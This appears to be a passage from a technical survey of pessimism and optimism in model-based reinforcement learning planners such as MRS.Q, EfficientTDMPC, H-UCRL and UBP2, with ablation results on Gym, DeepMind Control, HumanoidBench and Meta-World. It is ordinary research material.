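MRS.Q takes the minimum over all ten value heads both in the value targets and in the planner. Chang and colleagues built it from MR.Q, the agent without a planner, after finding that overestimation caused the damage from planning. MRS.Q plans with MPPI and TD-MPC2's settings, but its return estimate differs from the one described earlier in two ways. First, the dynamics model also predicts whether the episode ends, and the planner counts rewards and values after a predicted end as zero. Second, all ten heads evaluate the policy network's action at the last latent, and the planner adds the lowest value to the rewards.

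All ten heads learn from the same target,

y = r + γ min_{i=1,…,10} Q_i(s′, π(s′)).

This is the one-step form, whereas MRS.Q keeps MR.Q's three-step targets, which add up three rewards before using a predicted value. Three-step targets use predicted values less often, so the one-point underestimate in the earlier calculation would accumulate to about 33 points instead of 99. MRS.Q also makes one update per environment step instead of REDQ's 20. Both differences may explain why MRS.Q tolerates a ten-head minimum, though no experiment tests this.

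Both the value targets and the planner need the minimum because they apply the heads to unfamiliar inputs. In the value targets these are the policy network's actions, and in the planner they are the ends of high-scoring sequences. One inflated value in the planner could outweigh the predicted rewards of a better plan. Chang and colleagues add that using the same rule throughout keeps the planner's values consistent with those the heads learned.

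The other changes to MR.Q are small. Chang and colleagues removed the random noise from the agent's actions, normalised the latents as TD-MPC2 does, and raised the weights of the dynamics and episode-termination losses.

They tested MRS.Q on more than 50 tasks with the same settings throughout, training for a million steps with ten seeds per task. Scores use the same scales as the earlier comparison of planning agents. The fourth row gives the best result on each benchmark among TD-MPC2, TD-M(PC)², BMPC and BOOM:

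| Agent | Gym | DMControl | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| MR.Q (no planner) | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with a planner and two heads | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Best of the four earlier planning agents | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| SimbaV2 (no planner) | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

MRS.Q has the highest average on three of the four benchmarks, but its lead is clear only on HumanoidBench with hands. On Gym its 95% confidence interval overlaps those of MR.Q and SimbaV2, and on HumanoidBench without hands it overlaps TD-MPC2's.

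On Gym, taking the minimum mostly keeps planning from hurting performance. On Walker2d, MR.Q scored 6,039 without a planner and 169 with one. MRS.Q, which plans with the minimum, scored 5,699, roughly recovering the score without a planner. On HumanoidBench with hands, MRS.Q nearly doubled MR.Q's score. That comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because MR.Q repeated each action for two steps and MRS.Q did not, although Chang and colleagues report that MR.Q did slightly better with the repetition.

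BMPC, MR.Q, SimbaV2 and BOOM scored higher than MRS.Q on DMControl. BMPC's lead comes mostly from tasks with small bodies, such as Pendulum Swingup (852 to 577) and Cartpole Swingup Sparse (813 to 623). BMPC and MRS.Q score nearly the same on the four dog tasks, which have the most action dimensions.

### Which parts of MRS.Q matter

Chang and colleagues changed one part of MRS.Q at a time, with five seeds, and also added the ten-head minimum to TD-MPC2. Each number is the change in average score relative to the unmodified agent:

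| Change | Gym | DMControl | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRS.Q with 2 heads | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| MRS.Q with 5 heads | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| MRS.Q with 20 heads | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Minimum of a random pair instead of all ten | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Mean instead of minimum in the planner | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.19 |
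| Ten-head minimum added to TD-MPC2 | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.11 |

The benefit of extra heads levels off at about ten. Going from ten to twenty strengthens the penalty by about a fifth but changes no benchmark's score by more than 0.05.

Changing the number of heads changes both the strength of the penalty and the quality of the ensemble. The random-pair test helps to separate these effects because it keeps ten heads but has roughly the pessimism of two. On Gym, it loses 0.49, compared with 0.63 for an agent with only two heads. On HumanoidBench with hands, it loses 0.19, compared with 0.40. This suggests that weaker pessimism accounts for about three quarters of the two-head agent's loss on Gym and about half of its loss on HumanoidBench.

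Using the mean in the planner also greatly reduces performance on these two benchmarks, so pessimistic value targets alone are not enough. No ablation keeps the minimum in the planner and removes it from the value targets, so the table does not show whether pessimism in the planner alone would be enough.

Chang and colleagues conclude that taking the minimum improves TD-MPC2 on all four benchmarks, but the confidence interval for the gain on Gym, −0.08 to 0.21, includes zero. The gain on HumanoidBench with hands is more convincing, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.15. Even there, the modified TD-MPC2 reaches only about 0.33, well below MR.Q's 0.58. The minimum therefore explains only part of the difference between the two agents, and much of the rest probably comes from MR.Q's other design choices.

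Pessimism at the usual strength seems to make little difference on DMControl. Weakening it changed the score by between −0.04 and +0.01, while MRS.Q trails BMPC by 0.05. Doubling the heads to twenty lowered the score slightly. The ablations therefore give little support to Evers and colleagues, who cite MRS.Q as evidence that pessimism can hurt on DMControl.

### Minimum or explicit penalty

The minimum's main practical advantage is that it has no λ to tune. MRS.Q uses ten heads on every task, whereas Feng and colleagues had to vary λ. Like a penalty with a fixed λ, the minimum also ranks plans the same way when all rewards are ten times larger, and it penalises disagreement even when values are negative.

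The number of heads plays the role of λ but is harder to adjust, because a stronger penalty requires training more heads. Large values of λ have no practical equivalent, since even with 500 heads the minimum is only about three standard deviations below the mean. Weakening the penalty is easier, because the agent can take the minimum over a random subset of the heads, as REDQ does.

The minimum is also more sensitive to an extremely low value because it depends on a single head. If the second head's value for plan B were 0 instead of 70, the minimum would fall by 70 points, while the mean minus 1.38 spreads would fall by about 48. One head that is far too low can therefore make the planner reject a good plan, and a larger ensemble is more likely to contain such a head.

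The explicit penalty can also lower a plan's score when one head's estimate rises. If the first head rated plan B at 300 instead of 140, the mean would rise to 138, but the spread would rise to 83, and the score at λ = 1.38 would fall from about 74 to 24. The minimum would stay at 70. In general, raising an estimate that is already more than 1/λ spreads above the mean lowers the penalised score, whereas raising any head's estimate never lowers the minimum.

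An explicit penalty can also vary its strength from plan to plan. In PL-MPC, Boyalakuntla and colleagues keep TD-MPC2's average of a random pair in the planner and subtract η(u)·u, where u is the spread of the heads at the end of the plan. The coefficient is

η(u) = η_max · sigmoid((u − μ_u)/σ_u),

where μ_u and σ_u are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of recent spreads. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A plan with typical disagreement gets half of η_max, and one with a spread two standard deviations above the usual gets 88%. The penalty therefore grows faster than the spread, which a minimum cannot achieve. The value targets still use the minimum of a random pair.

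PL-MPC also changes the value targets and the training of the policy network, so its results don't show the effect of the penalty alone. On HumanoidBench's hardest balancing task, its return was 387, with a standard deviation of 255 across seeds, compared with 98 for TD-M(PC)². On the Run task, its return was 658, with a standard deviation of 355, compared with 852 for TD-M(PC)².

The ten heads cost less than the planner does. Chang and colleagues timed a million steps on HalfCheetah:

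| Agent | Hours |
|---|---|
| MR.Q | 10 |
| MR.Q with ten heads | 16 |
| TD-MPC2 | 45 |
| MRS.Q | 53 |

Without a planner, ten heads add six hours, or 60%. In MRS.Q, the planner accounts for most of the remaining 37 hours. The ten heads have about 7.9 million parameters, compared with 3.2 million for TD-MPC2's five. This difference could matter more on a robot's onboard computer than on a large GPU.

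Chang and colleagues did not compare the minimum with an explicit penalty of the same strength. A direct test would keep MRS.Q's ten heads, replace the minimum in both places with the mean minus 1.67 measured spreads, and change nothing else. If the scores stayed the same, the benefit would come from the strength of the pessimism, and an engineer could get it from fewer heads with a larger λ, as long as their spread still predicted their errors well.

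## Where in the algorithm to be pessimistic, and on which tasks

MRS.Q takes the minimum over its heads in the value targets and in the planner. EfficientTDMPC mostly uses plain averages and penalises disagreement only when it replans from stored states to train the policy network. The designs differ mainly in which mistakes they rely on new data to correct.

### Three places for a pessimistic objective

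An agent with a planner can mark down uncertain estimates in three places:

- The value targets, which the value heads learn to predict.
- The targets that train the policy network. In BMPC and its descendants, these include the plans that reanalyze computes from stored states.
- The plans that the agent executes.

Four of the agents discussed so far combine them differently:

| Agent | Value targets | What the policy network learns from | Executed plans |
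|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Minimum of a random pair | Maximising the mean value | Mean |
| Feng and colleagues' agent | Recorded actions only | Weighted imitation of recorded actions | Penalty on the spread |
| MRS.Q | Minimum of ten | Maximising value, without imitating the planner | Minimum of ten |
| EfficientTDMPC | Mean | Imitating the planner, with a penalty when it replans | Mean over heads and depths |

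Pessimism in the value targets changes the learned values and can accumulate from one target to the next, whereas pessimism in a planner changes only which plan the agent chooses. With a penalty of one spread, plan A in the running example beats plan B, but the agent discards both scores after choosing. If the policy network then learns plan A, later value targets use the ordinary mean estimate for its actions, so the penalty doesn't push the values down from one update to the next. The policy may still learn a safe action that is worse than the one it rejected.

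### Why replanned targets may need more caution

When the agent executes a plan it has overrated, the real outcome corrects the estimate. Feng and colleagues call this "an intrinsic self-calibration mechanism" of learning by trial and error.

Reanalyze has no such mechanism because it never executes its plans in the environment. It plans from an old state and stores the result as a target for the policy network. Suppose the planner estimates an unfamiliar action at 118 when its true value is 90, and a familiar alternative is worth 100. An agent that executes the unfamiliar action loses 10 points and gets data that pull the estimate down. If reanalyze picks the same action, the policy network learns to propose it. The value target for that state then uses the proposed action with a predicted reward and next latent, so the target can stay near 118. When γ is 0.99, almost all of the error carries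 over to earlier states.

Evers and colleagues therefore penalise uncertainty only during reanalyze. In the thesis, Evers goes further and argues that the acting planner should exploit errors, "because this is how we collect new data to get those errors fixed". Using 64 samples instead of 512 during reanalyze slightly improved results on HumanoidBench, which Evers attributes to the weaker search exploiting fewer errors. But this effect should be small, because the planner keeps one sample in eight as an elite in both cases. By the earlier arithmetic, the elites of one round are overestimated by about 1.6σ with 64 samples and 1.65σ with 512.

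The claim that nothing corrects a replanned target is also a little too strong. The acting planner uses the same networks and receives candidates from the policy network, so the agent may well try the overrated action when it next reaches a similar state, and the outcome can then correct the target. This correction fails if the agent no longer visits such states, which is likely for old states in the buffer.

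It can also fail because the two planners in EfficientTDMPC maximise different scores. The acting planner looks six steps ahead and averages over the depths, so one value prediction carries about a sixth of the weight. The reanalyze planner looks three steps ahead and relies entirely on the value at the end. An inflated value can therefore lead the reanalyze planner to choose an action sequence that the acting planner would not.

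Replanned targets are also common: reanalyze produces about two for every environment step.

### The penalty in EfficientTDMPC

During reanalyze, the planner maximises

J = mean(Ĝ(i, j)) − β · SE, where SE = std(Ĝ(i, j)) / √8.

Each of the eight estimates Ĝ(i, j) pairs one of four dynamics heads with one of two value heads. SE is the standard error of the mean, which measures how far the average of eight independent estimates would typically be from the average of infinitely many. Evers and colleagues set β to 10, so they deduct 10/√8, or about 3.5, standard deviations. The thesis divides by √7 instead, the usual correction for a small sample, which gives about 3.8.

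The next table shows the strength of each β in their experiments. It applies the penalty to two plans with the means and spreads of plans A and B, as if eight estimates had produced them:

| β | Deduction in spreads | Score of plan A | Score of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 106 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 99.5 | 97.7 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 98.5 | 81.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 95.0 | 22.8 |
| 30 | 10.6 | 85.0 | −144 |

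At β = 10 the penalty is about twice as strong as MRS.Q's ten-head minimum, which deducts about 1.7 spreads. With eight dynamics heads there would be 16 estimates, and the same β would deduct only 2.5 spreads, so a larger ensemble needs a larger β to keep the penalty equally strong.

Evers and colleagues acknowledge that the formula underestimates the true variance because the estimates share heads and so are not independent, but they report that this causes no problem in practice.

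The size of the underestimate follows from the earlier model, in which the error of Ĝ(i, j) is d_i + v_j with independent parts. The true variance of the mean is σ_d²/4 + σ_v²/2, while the formula gives, on average,

(1/8) · (3σ_d²/4 + σ_v²/2).

If both kinds of head contribute equally, the true standard error is about 2.2 times the estimated one, so β = 10 subtracts about 4.6 true standard errors. Tuning β would correct for a constant factor, but the factor is 1.6 when only the dynamics heads disagree and 2.8 when only the value heads do. For the same true standard error, the objective therefore subtracts about 1.7 times as much when the disagreement is in the dynamics heads as when it is in the value heads.

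### Testing pessimistic reanalyze

Evers and colleagues tested β values of 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 on HumanoidBench's Walk task with hands. Moderate values improved the return significantly, and they chose β = 10. The thesis repeats the sweep on two DeepMind Control tasks. The effect was mixed on Reacher Hard, and larger values of β lowered the return on Dog Run.

In the thesis, Evers therefore used the penalty on all HumanoidBench tasks and no DeepMind Control tasks. After comparing β = 10 with β = 0 on eight tasks, Evers and colleagues later replaced this choice by benchmark with a rule that sets β = 10 for tasks whose episodes can end before the time limit and β = 0 for all others. Evers thinks the penalty probably accounts for much of EfficientTDMPC's gain on HumanoidBench.

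To see how the penalty affects individual plans, Evers and colleagues plotted imagined rollouts with and without it, from four states on each of three DeepMind Control tasks. With the penalty, the planner tended to choose plans on which the dynamics heads predicted similar latents, even where the predicted return stayed competitive. The penalty therefore steers the search as intended. The plots don't show whether the chosen plans were better, and the final agent doesn't use the penalty on this benchmark.

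Evers and colleagues also tested whether executed plans need the penalty. On four HumanoidBench tasks with five seeds each, they compared applying it only during reanalyze with applying it in all planning, using β = 10 in both cases. Penalising the acting planner as well brought no improvement.

This fits Evers's argument but doesn't confirm it. If executed mistakes are valuable as data, a strong penalty on acting should slow learning, but the reported result is only that the penalty did not help. The penalised version also applied the penalty in evaluation episodes, where the agent collects no training data. Caution might have slowed learning somewhat but raised return at test time, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

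The experiments also lack an agent that penalises only its executed plans, so they can't show whether pessimism while acting would have worked equally well by itself. Running all four combinations with the evaluation planner held fixed would answer both questions. It is also unclear whether the penalty needs the four dynamics heads or whether disagreement between the two value heads would be enough. Evers suggests that enabling this penalty may be the ensemble's main benefit but did not test this idea.

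### When pessimism in executed plans helps

Two results support pessimism while acting. MRS.Q's score on HumanoidBench with hands fell by about a third when its planner used the mean of the heads instead of the minimum. Feng and colleagues found that a penalty on executed plans helped a robot that started from recorded data.

The choice of benchmark can't fully explain the conflict with MRS.Q, since both groups tested on HumanoidBench with hands. Several differences in design could:

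- MRS.Q's policy network doesn't imitate the planner, and the agent does no replanning. In EfficientTDMPC, a cautious policy network supplies 24 of the 512 candidates for every executed plan, and the value heads estimate the return of following that cautious policy. Some of the pessimism therefore reaches the acting planner indirectly. MRS.Q has to apply it directly.
- EfficientTDMPC's acting score already limits the damage from a single inflated value, because it averages over four dynamics heads and six depths. MRS.Q has one dynamics model and adds the terminal value at full weight, so an inflated value does more harm.
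- Without the minimum in its planner, MRS.Q still learns from pessimistic value targets. EfficientTDMPC's value targets are neutral. The two experiments therefore remove or add pessimism from different starting points.

No experiment separates these explanations. Adding pessimistic reanalyze to MRS.Q would require changing how its policy network learns, but Evers and colleagues could easily set the acting horizon to three, remove the depth average, and test the acting penalty again. If the penalty then helped, the depth average would be the likely reason it did not help before.

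The conflict with Feng and colleagues is easier to resolve. Their robot had at most 20 trials after its offline training, while EfficientTDMPC trains on HumanoidBench for a million steps, or at least a thousand episodes. Executing a mistake is worthwhile only if enough training follows to make use of the data. With 20 trials, each failure uses up a twentieth of them. Feng and colleagues also note that conservative policies limit exploration online.

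The same reasoning suggests planning neutrally while new data are still useful and pessimistically once training ends. This reasoning also assumes that mistakes do little harm, which is true for a simulated humanoid, but a real one may break when it falls.

### The early-termination pattern

In ablations by Chang and colleagues, weakening the minimum barely affected results on DeepMind Control. They similarly conclude that countering overestimation matters most in high-dimensional tasks with early termination.

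Results from other agents roughly agree. Feng and colleagues needed their largest λ for the one-legged hopper, a Gym task in which a fall ends the episode. Spieler and Behnke's penalty made almost no difference to BMPC on DeepMind Control, but it raised BMPC's average return on HumanoidBench when the Reach task is excluded.

Evers and colleagues also cite evidence that the opposite of pessimism can help on DeepMind Control tasks. *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (Oren, van der Vaart and colleagues, 2024) uses greedier value targets in TD3 and SAC, two standard agents without planners. The agents still act with the usual policy network, but their value targets are computed for a better policy.

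One way to do this is to train the value network with an expectile loss, which penalises underestimates and overestimates unequally. With an expectile parameter τ of 0.75, an underestimate is penalised three times as much as an overestimate of the same size. If a state's targets are 90 and 110 equally often, squared error leads to a prediction of 100, and the expectile loss to 105.

On every DeepMind Control task tested, the modified agents matched or significantly beat the originals. Return increased as τ rose to 0.8 and fell at higher values. In most environments, return improved without any increase in overestimation. A second method, which samples 64 actions from the policy network and uses the one with the highest value, gave similar gains in most environments, so the benefit doesn't depend on the expectile loss.

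This supports the pattern only indirectly. Oren and colleagues report no comparison with tasks that end early, so greedier targets might help there too. TD3 also takes the minimum of two networks in its targets, so the greedier targets may partly undo an existing underestimate. Their work is also not independent of EfficientTDMPC, because Oren and Böhmer co-wrote both papers.

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to the policy network's parameters, without a planner or an ensemble. Before each update, it finds a small change to the parameters that would lower the expected return. It then computes the gradient at those worse parameters and uses it to update the original ones. Under a simple model of uncertainty about the parameters, this amounts to improving a policy from the lower tail of the plausible ones.

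The change mostly affects rare actions. Suppose the policy samples from a standard normal distribution and draws an action three units from the mean. With a perturbation of 0.1, their formula makes the gradient about 30% larger if the action turned out worse than average and about 24% smaller if it turned out better, so the policy moves away from rare failures faster than towards rare successes.

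Mani and colleagues added the method to several existing agents, with five seeds per task. It improved safety, return or both on Gym's Ant and Walker2d, where each fall counts as a violation. It also helped on two Safety Gym tasks, where a simple robot incurs costs for entering hazardous areas or pressing the wrong button, not for falling. This suggests that the relevant property may be how severe a mistake is rather than whether it ends the episode. The study doesn't compare tasks by termination, so it is weak evidence either way.

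Several results fit the pattern poorly. On HumanoidBench without hands, where a fall can also end an episode, weakening MRS.Q's minimum hurt performance much less than it did with hands, so the number of action dimensions may also matter. It can't be the only factor, because Gym's small robots benefit from pessimism and DeepMind Control's dog, with 38 action dimensions, apparently doesn't. Planning itself also hurts performance on tasks of fixed length, as it did for MR.Q on DeepMind Control and on HalfCheetah, a Gym task that never ends early.

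### Possible explanations

All the explanations for this pattern are hypotheses. Chang and colleagues suggest that DeepMind Control may need less pessimism because its rewards are dense and smoother and its episodes don't terminate early.

Termination could matter because a fall loses more reward when it ends the episode. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, so staying upright forever is worth 100 points. If a fall ends the episode, the robot loses all 100. If the episode continues and the robot needs 50 steps to get up, it loses about 39. An agent that underestimates the probability of a fall by 10 percentage points overrates its plan by 10 points in the first case and about 4 in the second. The value also drops more abruptly at the point of falling when the episode ends there, and neural networks tend to smooth over abrupt drops.

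Termination also changes the data. When episodes have a fixed length, the buffer fills with data from fallen robots trying to get up, and the value heads learn from the low rewards after a fall. If a fall ends the episode, the buffer has no such data.

This gap could be a particular problem for EfficientTDMPC. The return estimate, value target and training losses that Evers and colleagues give include no term for the end of an episode. For a latent just after a fall, the value target adds a predicted reward to the value of another predicted latent, and no real data correct that sum. The penalty might partly compensate by steering plans away from such latents. But MRS.Q predicts the end of an episode and also benefits from pessimism, so a missing termination term can't be the full explanation.

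Another possible explanation is exploration. An agent that tries an action whose value it overestimates can use the remaining steps of a fixed-length episode to recover and learn. It may then correct its errors quickly, in which case pessimism mainly keeps it from trying useful actions. This would explain why stronger penalties reduced the return on Dog Run.

Researchers could test the effect of termination by changing only that rule in each task. They could end DeepMind Control's Humanoid Walk episodes at the first fall, let HumanoidBench's Walk continue after a fall, and repeat the sweep over β on the original and modified versions of both. Comparing the two original tasks can't isolate the effect of termination, because they also differ in the robot, the action dimensions and the rewards.

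### Limits of the rule

Evers and colleagues chose the rule on the benchmarks where they report EfficientTDMPC's results, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested it on others. They used HumanoidBench's Walk task both in the β sweep and as one of the 14 tasks in the final average. Choosing the best of several settings also inflates its measured advantage, for the same reason that a planner overestimates the value of its best plan. If all five values of β were equally good, the one that measured best would on average appear 1.16 standard errors better than it is. The improvement on Walk is clear enough that it is unlikely to be pure luck, but its size may be overstated.

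Gym would be a good test because it contains both kinds of task. The rule predicts that β = 10 helps on Hopper and Walker2d but not on HalfCheetah. Meta-World's episodes all have a fixed length, so the penalty should not help there.

Under the rule, pessimism is also either on or off, with no guidance about its strength. Evers calls the ability to set pessimism for each task "both a feature and a limitation". *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) instead adjusts pessimism automatically during training, using a small validation buffer of transitions to minimise the error of the value targets. This method had the lowest value error of the adjustment methods compared when added to two versions of SAC.

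That method sets the pessimism of value targets and would be hard to transfer to reanalyze. A validation buffer contains actions the agent executed, while pessimistic reanalyze guards against errors on actions the agent never tried. The error could therefore be small on the buffer and large on the replanned actions. The agent could measure the error on replanned actions only by executing some of them, which would also supply the missing data.

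## Adding the spread instead: optimistic planning for exploration

Penalising disagreement has a cost for an agent that can still collect data. The agent learns most from actions whose outcomes its heads predict differently, and the penalty keeps it away from those actions. The optimistic objective reverses the sign and turns the spread into a bonus:

J = mean(Ĝ_1, …, Ĝ_N) + λ · std(Ĝ_1, …, Ĝ_N).

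With λ = 1, plan B in the running example scores 129.5 and plan A scores 101.4. The neutral objective already prefers B, so the bonus only widens the gap. The bonus changes the choice when the more uncertain plan has a slightly lower mean. If B's mean were 90 instead of 106, a neutral planner would always choose A, and the heads would keep disagreeing about B. With any λ above 0.45, the planner would choose B, and the agent would observe its actual return.

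The bonus also increases the planner's overestimation. In the earlier search over 512 plans like B, the mean of five heads overestimated the winning plan by about 32 points. A bonus of one spread raises that to about 60. Optimistic planning therefore favors the errors that pessimistic planning avoids, which makes sense only if the agent executes the plan and trains on the result.

The literature uses the word "optimistic" inconsistently. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski et al., 2024) lists two "mechanisms to increase optimism" in BRO, an agent without a planner. One adds an exploration bonus, and the other replaces the minimum of two value networks with their mean in the value targets. The mean adds no bonus for disagreement, so it is neutral, and optimistic only compared with the minimum.

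### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

Optimism in the face of uncertainty means choosing the option with the highest return still consistent with the data. The agent then either earns that return or collects data that correct its overestimate.

A short calculation shows how the two signs differ. Suppose the true return G(a) of every plan a lies within β spreads s(a) of the mean estimate m(a). An optimistic planner picks the plan â with the highest upper limit U(a) = m(a) + βs(a). The truly best plan a* cannot return more than U(a*), which is at most U(â), so

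G(a*) − G(â) ≤ U(â) − G(â) ≤ 2β · s(â).

A pessimistic planner picks the plan with the highest lower limit L(a) = m(a) − βs(a). Its choice returns at least L(â), which is at least L(a*), so

G(a*) − G(â) ≤ G(a*) − L(a*) ≤ 2β · s(a*).

An optimistic planner's loss is limited by the ensemble's disagreement about the plan it executes, and executing that plan reduces the disagreement. A pessimistic planner's loss depends on disagreement about the best plan, which may never shrink if the agent never tries that plan. Pessimism has the advantage in offline learning because the agent collects no new data about the plan an optimistic planner chooses, while the recordings may already cover the best plan well if a competent controller produced them.

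*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) traces the principle to algorithms for problems small enough to list every state in a table. R-Max (2003) is optimistic about rewards, and UCRL (2010) is optimistic about where actions lead. UCRL's cumulative regret, the total return it loses relative to the best policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average loss per episode is about ten times smaller after 10,000 episodes than after 100.

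### H-UCRL: planning over plausible outcomes

UCRL searches over policies and over every dynamics model that fits the data, which is intractable when states are continuous. Curi and colleagues' agent, H-UCRL, makes the search practical. An ensemble supplies a mean prediction μ(s, a) and an uncertainty Σ(s, a) for the next state. The plausible next states are

μ(s, a) + βΣ(s, a)η,

where each entry of η lies between −1 and 1. The planner chooses η along with the action, as if the agent could control which plausible outcome occurs. If the model predicts that a push moves a cart to 2.0 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.3 and β = 1, the planner may pick any position from 1.7 to 2.3. The "H" stands for "hallucinated", because the agent can execute only the action and not η.

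Any ordinary planner can solve this enlarged problem, but the search is bigger because each step has one extra number to choose for every dimension of the state. Unlike a plain bonus for dynamics disagreement, H-UCRL raises a plan's score for uncertainty only if some plausible outcome would give a higher reward.

Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with greedy planning, which averages over the ensemble as PETS does, and with Thompson sampling, which plans with one randomly chosen network for a whole episode. All three used ensembles of five networks. One task was to swing up a pendulum, with reward given only near the upright position and a penalty for every action. Without the penalty, all three methods swung it up. At the highest penalty, only H-UCRL did, while the other two settled on doing nothing, which avoided the penalty.

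All the methods did equally well on Reacher and Pusher, two robot-arm tasks with smoothly varying rewards. When Curi and colleagues made Reacher's reward sparse, H-UCRL did better than the other methods. It also learned faster on HalfCheetah, even without an action penalty. Optimism therefore helped most when random variation in the actions rarely led to a reward.

Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, did find a benefit from optimism on Pusher, but their agent also had to learn the reward function, which Curi and colleagues' agent knew. Their method, HOT-GP, models the reward and the next state jointly. It draws a reward from the upper part of the predicted range, then takes the next state the model expects with that reward. This avoids a possible weakness of H-UCRL, which can plan towards states that the real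 system cannot reach. Bayrooti and colleagues suggest that this explains H-UCRL's weaker results on a task where a robot must visit valuable locations.

HOT-GP's results also show that optimism doesn't always help. In a simple U-shaped maze, greedy planning did as well as optimistic planning. In a larger maze with dead ends, greedy planning learned nothing useful, and the most optimistic setting did best. The agent did worse when it trained on imagined rollouts of five steps instead of one, which Bayrooti and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating in the model that guides the optimism. Because its early reward estimates are also unreliable, HOT-GP becomes more optimistic as training proceeds.

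### UBP2: bonuses in TD-MPC2's planner

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, bring optimism into the family of agents that descends from TD-MPC. Their agent receives no numerical reward. It shows pairs of recorded segments, each 10 steps long, to a judge who picks the better one, and it learns a reward function from those choices. The judge in the experiments is a program that uses the task's true reward. If the learned rewards of two segments add up to R_1 and R_2, the model's probability that the judge prefers the first is

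exp(R_1) / (exp(R_1) + exp(R_2)).

Sums of 3 and 2 give a probability of 0.73. Training adjusts the reward heads until these probabilities match the judge's choices.

UBP2 has ensembles of reward, dynamics and value heads. Its planner keeps TD-MPC2's search settings but looks 7 or 11 steps ahead, depending on the task. It maximises

Σ_{u=0}^{H−1} γ^u [mean(R) + λ_r d_r + λ_d d_d] + γ^H [mean(Q) + λ_q d_q],

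where d_r, d_d and d_q measure the disagreement of the reward, dynamics and value heads at each point. For rewards, the measure tries to separate lack of data from randomness. For dynamics and values it is plain disagreement, which Nabail and colleagues acknowledge can include some randomness as well.

The dynamics term is in latent units, so λ_d has the same conversion problem as penalties on predicted states. UBP2 adjusts all three coefficients during training. The coefficient falls when the current policy network's actions are more uncertain than those of a slowly updated copy, and rises when they are less uncertain. The rule does not use returns, so it cannot measure whether the exploration improves performance.

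UBP2 is optimistic only in its planner, when it collects data. Its value learning is pessimistic because the value targets use the minimum of the value heads. Its policy network maximises the mean of the heads without a bonus. This combination is coherent because a bonus, like a penalty, accumulates when added to the value targets but not when added in the planner.

UBP2 plans only until the budget of comparisons from the judge runs out. After that, the policy network acts alone. Tests always use the policy network, without a bonus.

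Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks, with a million steps and 5 to 15 seeds per task. The score is the success rate averaged over all of training, so learning early raises it. UBP2 averaged 76.1. The same agent without optimism averaged 62.6, and two preference-based agents without a planner averaged 60.8 and 61.6. UBP2 beat its non-optimistic version on all ten tasks, six of them by a statistically significant margin. Two tasks, Sweep Into (36.4 against 1.1) and Drawer Open (77.7 against 43.7), account for about half of the total gain. Meta-World's episodes have a fixed length, so this result doesn't conflict with the evidence for pessimism, which comes mostly from tasks that can end early.

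The non-optimistic version lacks more than the planning bonuses. UBP2 also chooses its questions optimistically, favouring pairs whose first segment the reward heads expect the judge to prefer, plus a bonus where they disagree about it. Ablations with five seeds separate the parts. The last column gives the largest gap on any one task between that variant and the best variant:

| Variant | Average success | Largest gap on one task |
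|---|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1 | 13.8 |
| Without the reward bonus | 75.5 | 15.8 |
| Without the value bonus | 74.3 | 34.9 |
| Without the dynamics bonus | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| Without optimistic questions | 69.3 | 27.7 |
| Value bonus and optimistic questions only | 72.5 | 23.9 |
| Dynamics bonus and optimistic questions only | 70.8 | 23.8 |
| Reward bonus and optimistic questions only | 67.7 | 33.7 |
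| No optimism | 62.6 | 37.8 |

The three planning bonuses alone raise the average from 62.6 to 69.3, about half of the total gain. Choosing the questions optimistically adds the rest. Only the dynamics bonus makes a clear difference when removed. Removing each of the other two loses 0.6 and 1.8 points, which could be noise because the standard errors on single tasks often exceed 10 points. No variant combines optimistic questions with a neutral planner, so it is unclear whether the questions are useful without data from the optimistic planner.

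At test time, Nabail and colleagues also tried a planner that subtracted the disagreement instead of adding it. Success fell from 86.2 to 51.0 on Coffee Button, from 77.7 to 30.8 on Drawer Open and from 36.4 to 6.4 on Sweep Into, but only slightly on Faucet Open. They speculate that disagreement is a better guide to what is worth exploring than to risk. The test can't establish that, because it compares the penalised planner with a policy network that does no planning. The right control would be a planner that ignores the disagreement. Coefficients tuned for exploration may also be too large for a penalty.

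### What the regret bound covers

Nabail and colleagues prove that UBP2's cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average regret per episode tends to zero. The proof has the same structure as the earlier calculation. With large enough coefficients, the planner's score is an upper bound on the true return, apart from an error in the value estimate, and the bonuses shrink as data accumulate.

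The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Gaussian processes, statistical models that compute their own uncertainty from the data, can represent the dynamics and the reward.
- These models are calibrated, meaning that with high probability the true function stays within a known multiple of the predicted uncertainty everywhere.
- The planner finds the plan that maximises the score exactly.
- The uncertainty of the value function is proportional to the reward and dynamics uncertainty that accumulates along the plan.
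- The errors of the value estimates add up more slowly than the number of episodes.

UBP2 uses ensembles of neural networks and a sampling planner. Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that such ensembles "are not guaranteed to be as well-calibrated" as Gaussian processes. If all the heads share an error, the bonus is too small and the score may not be an upper bound.

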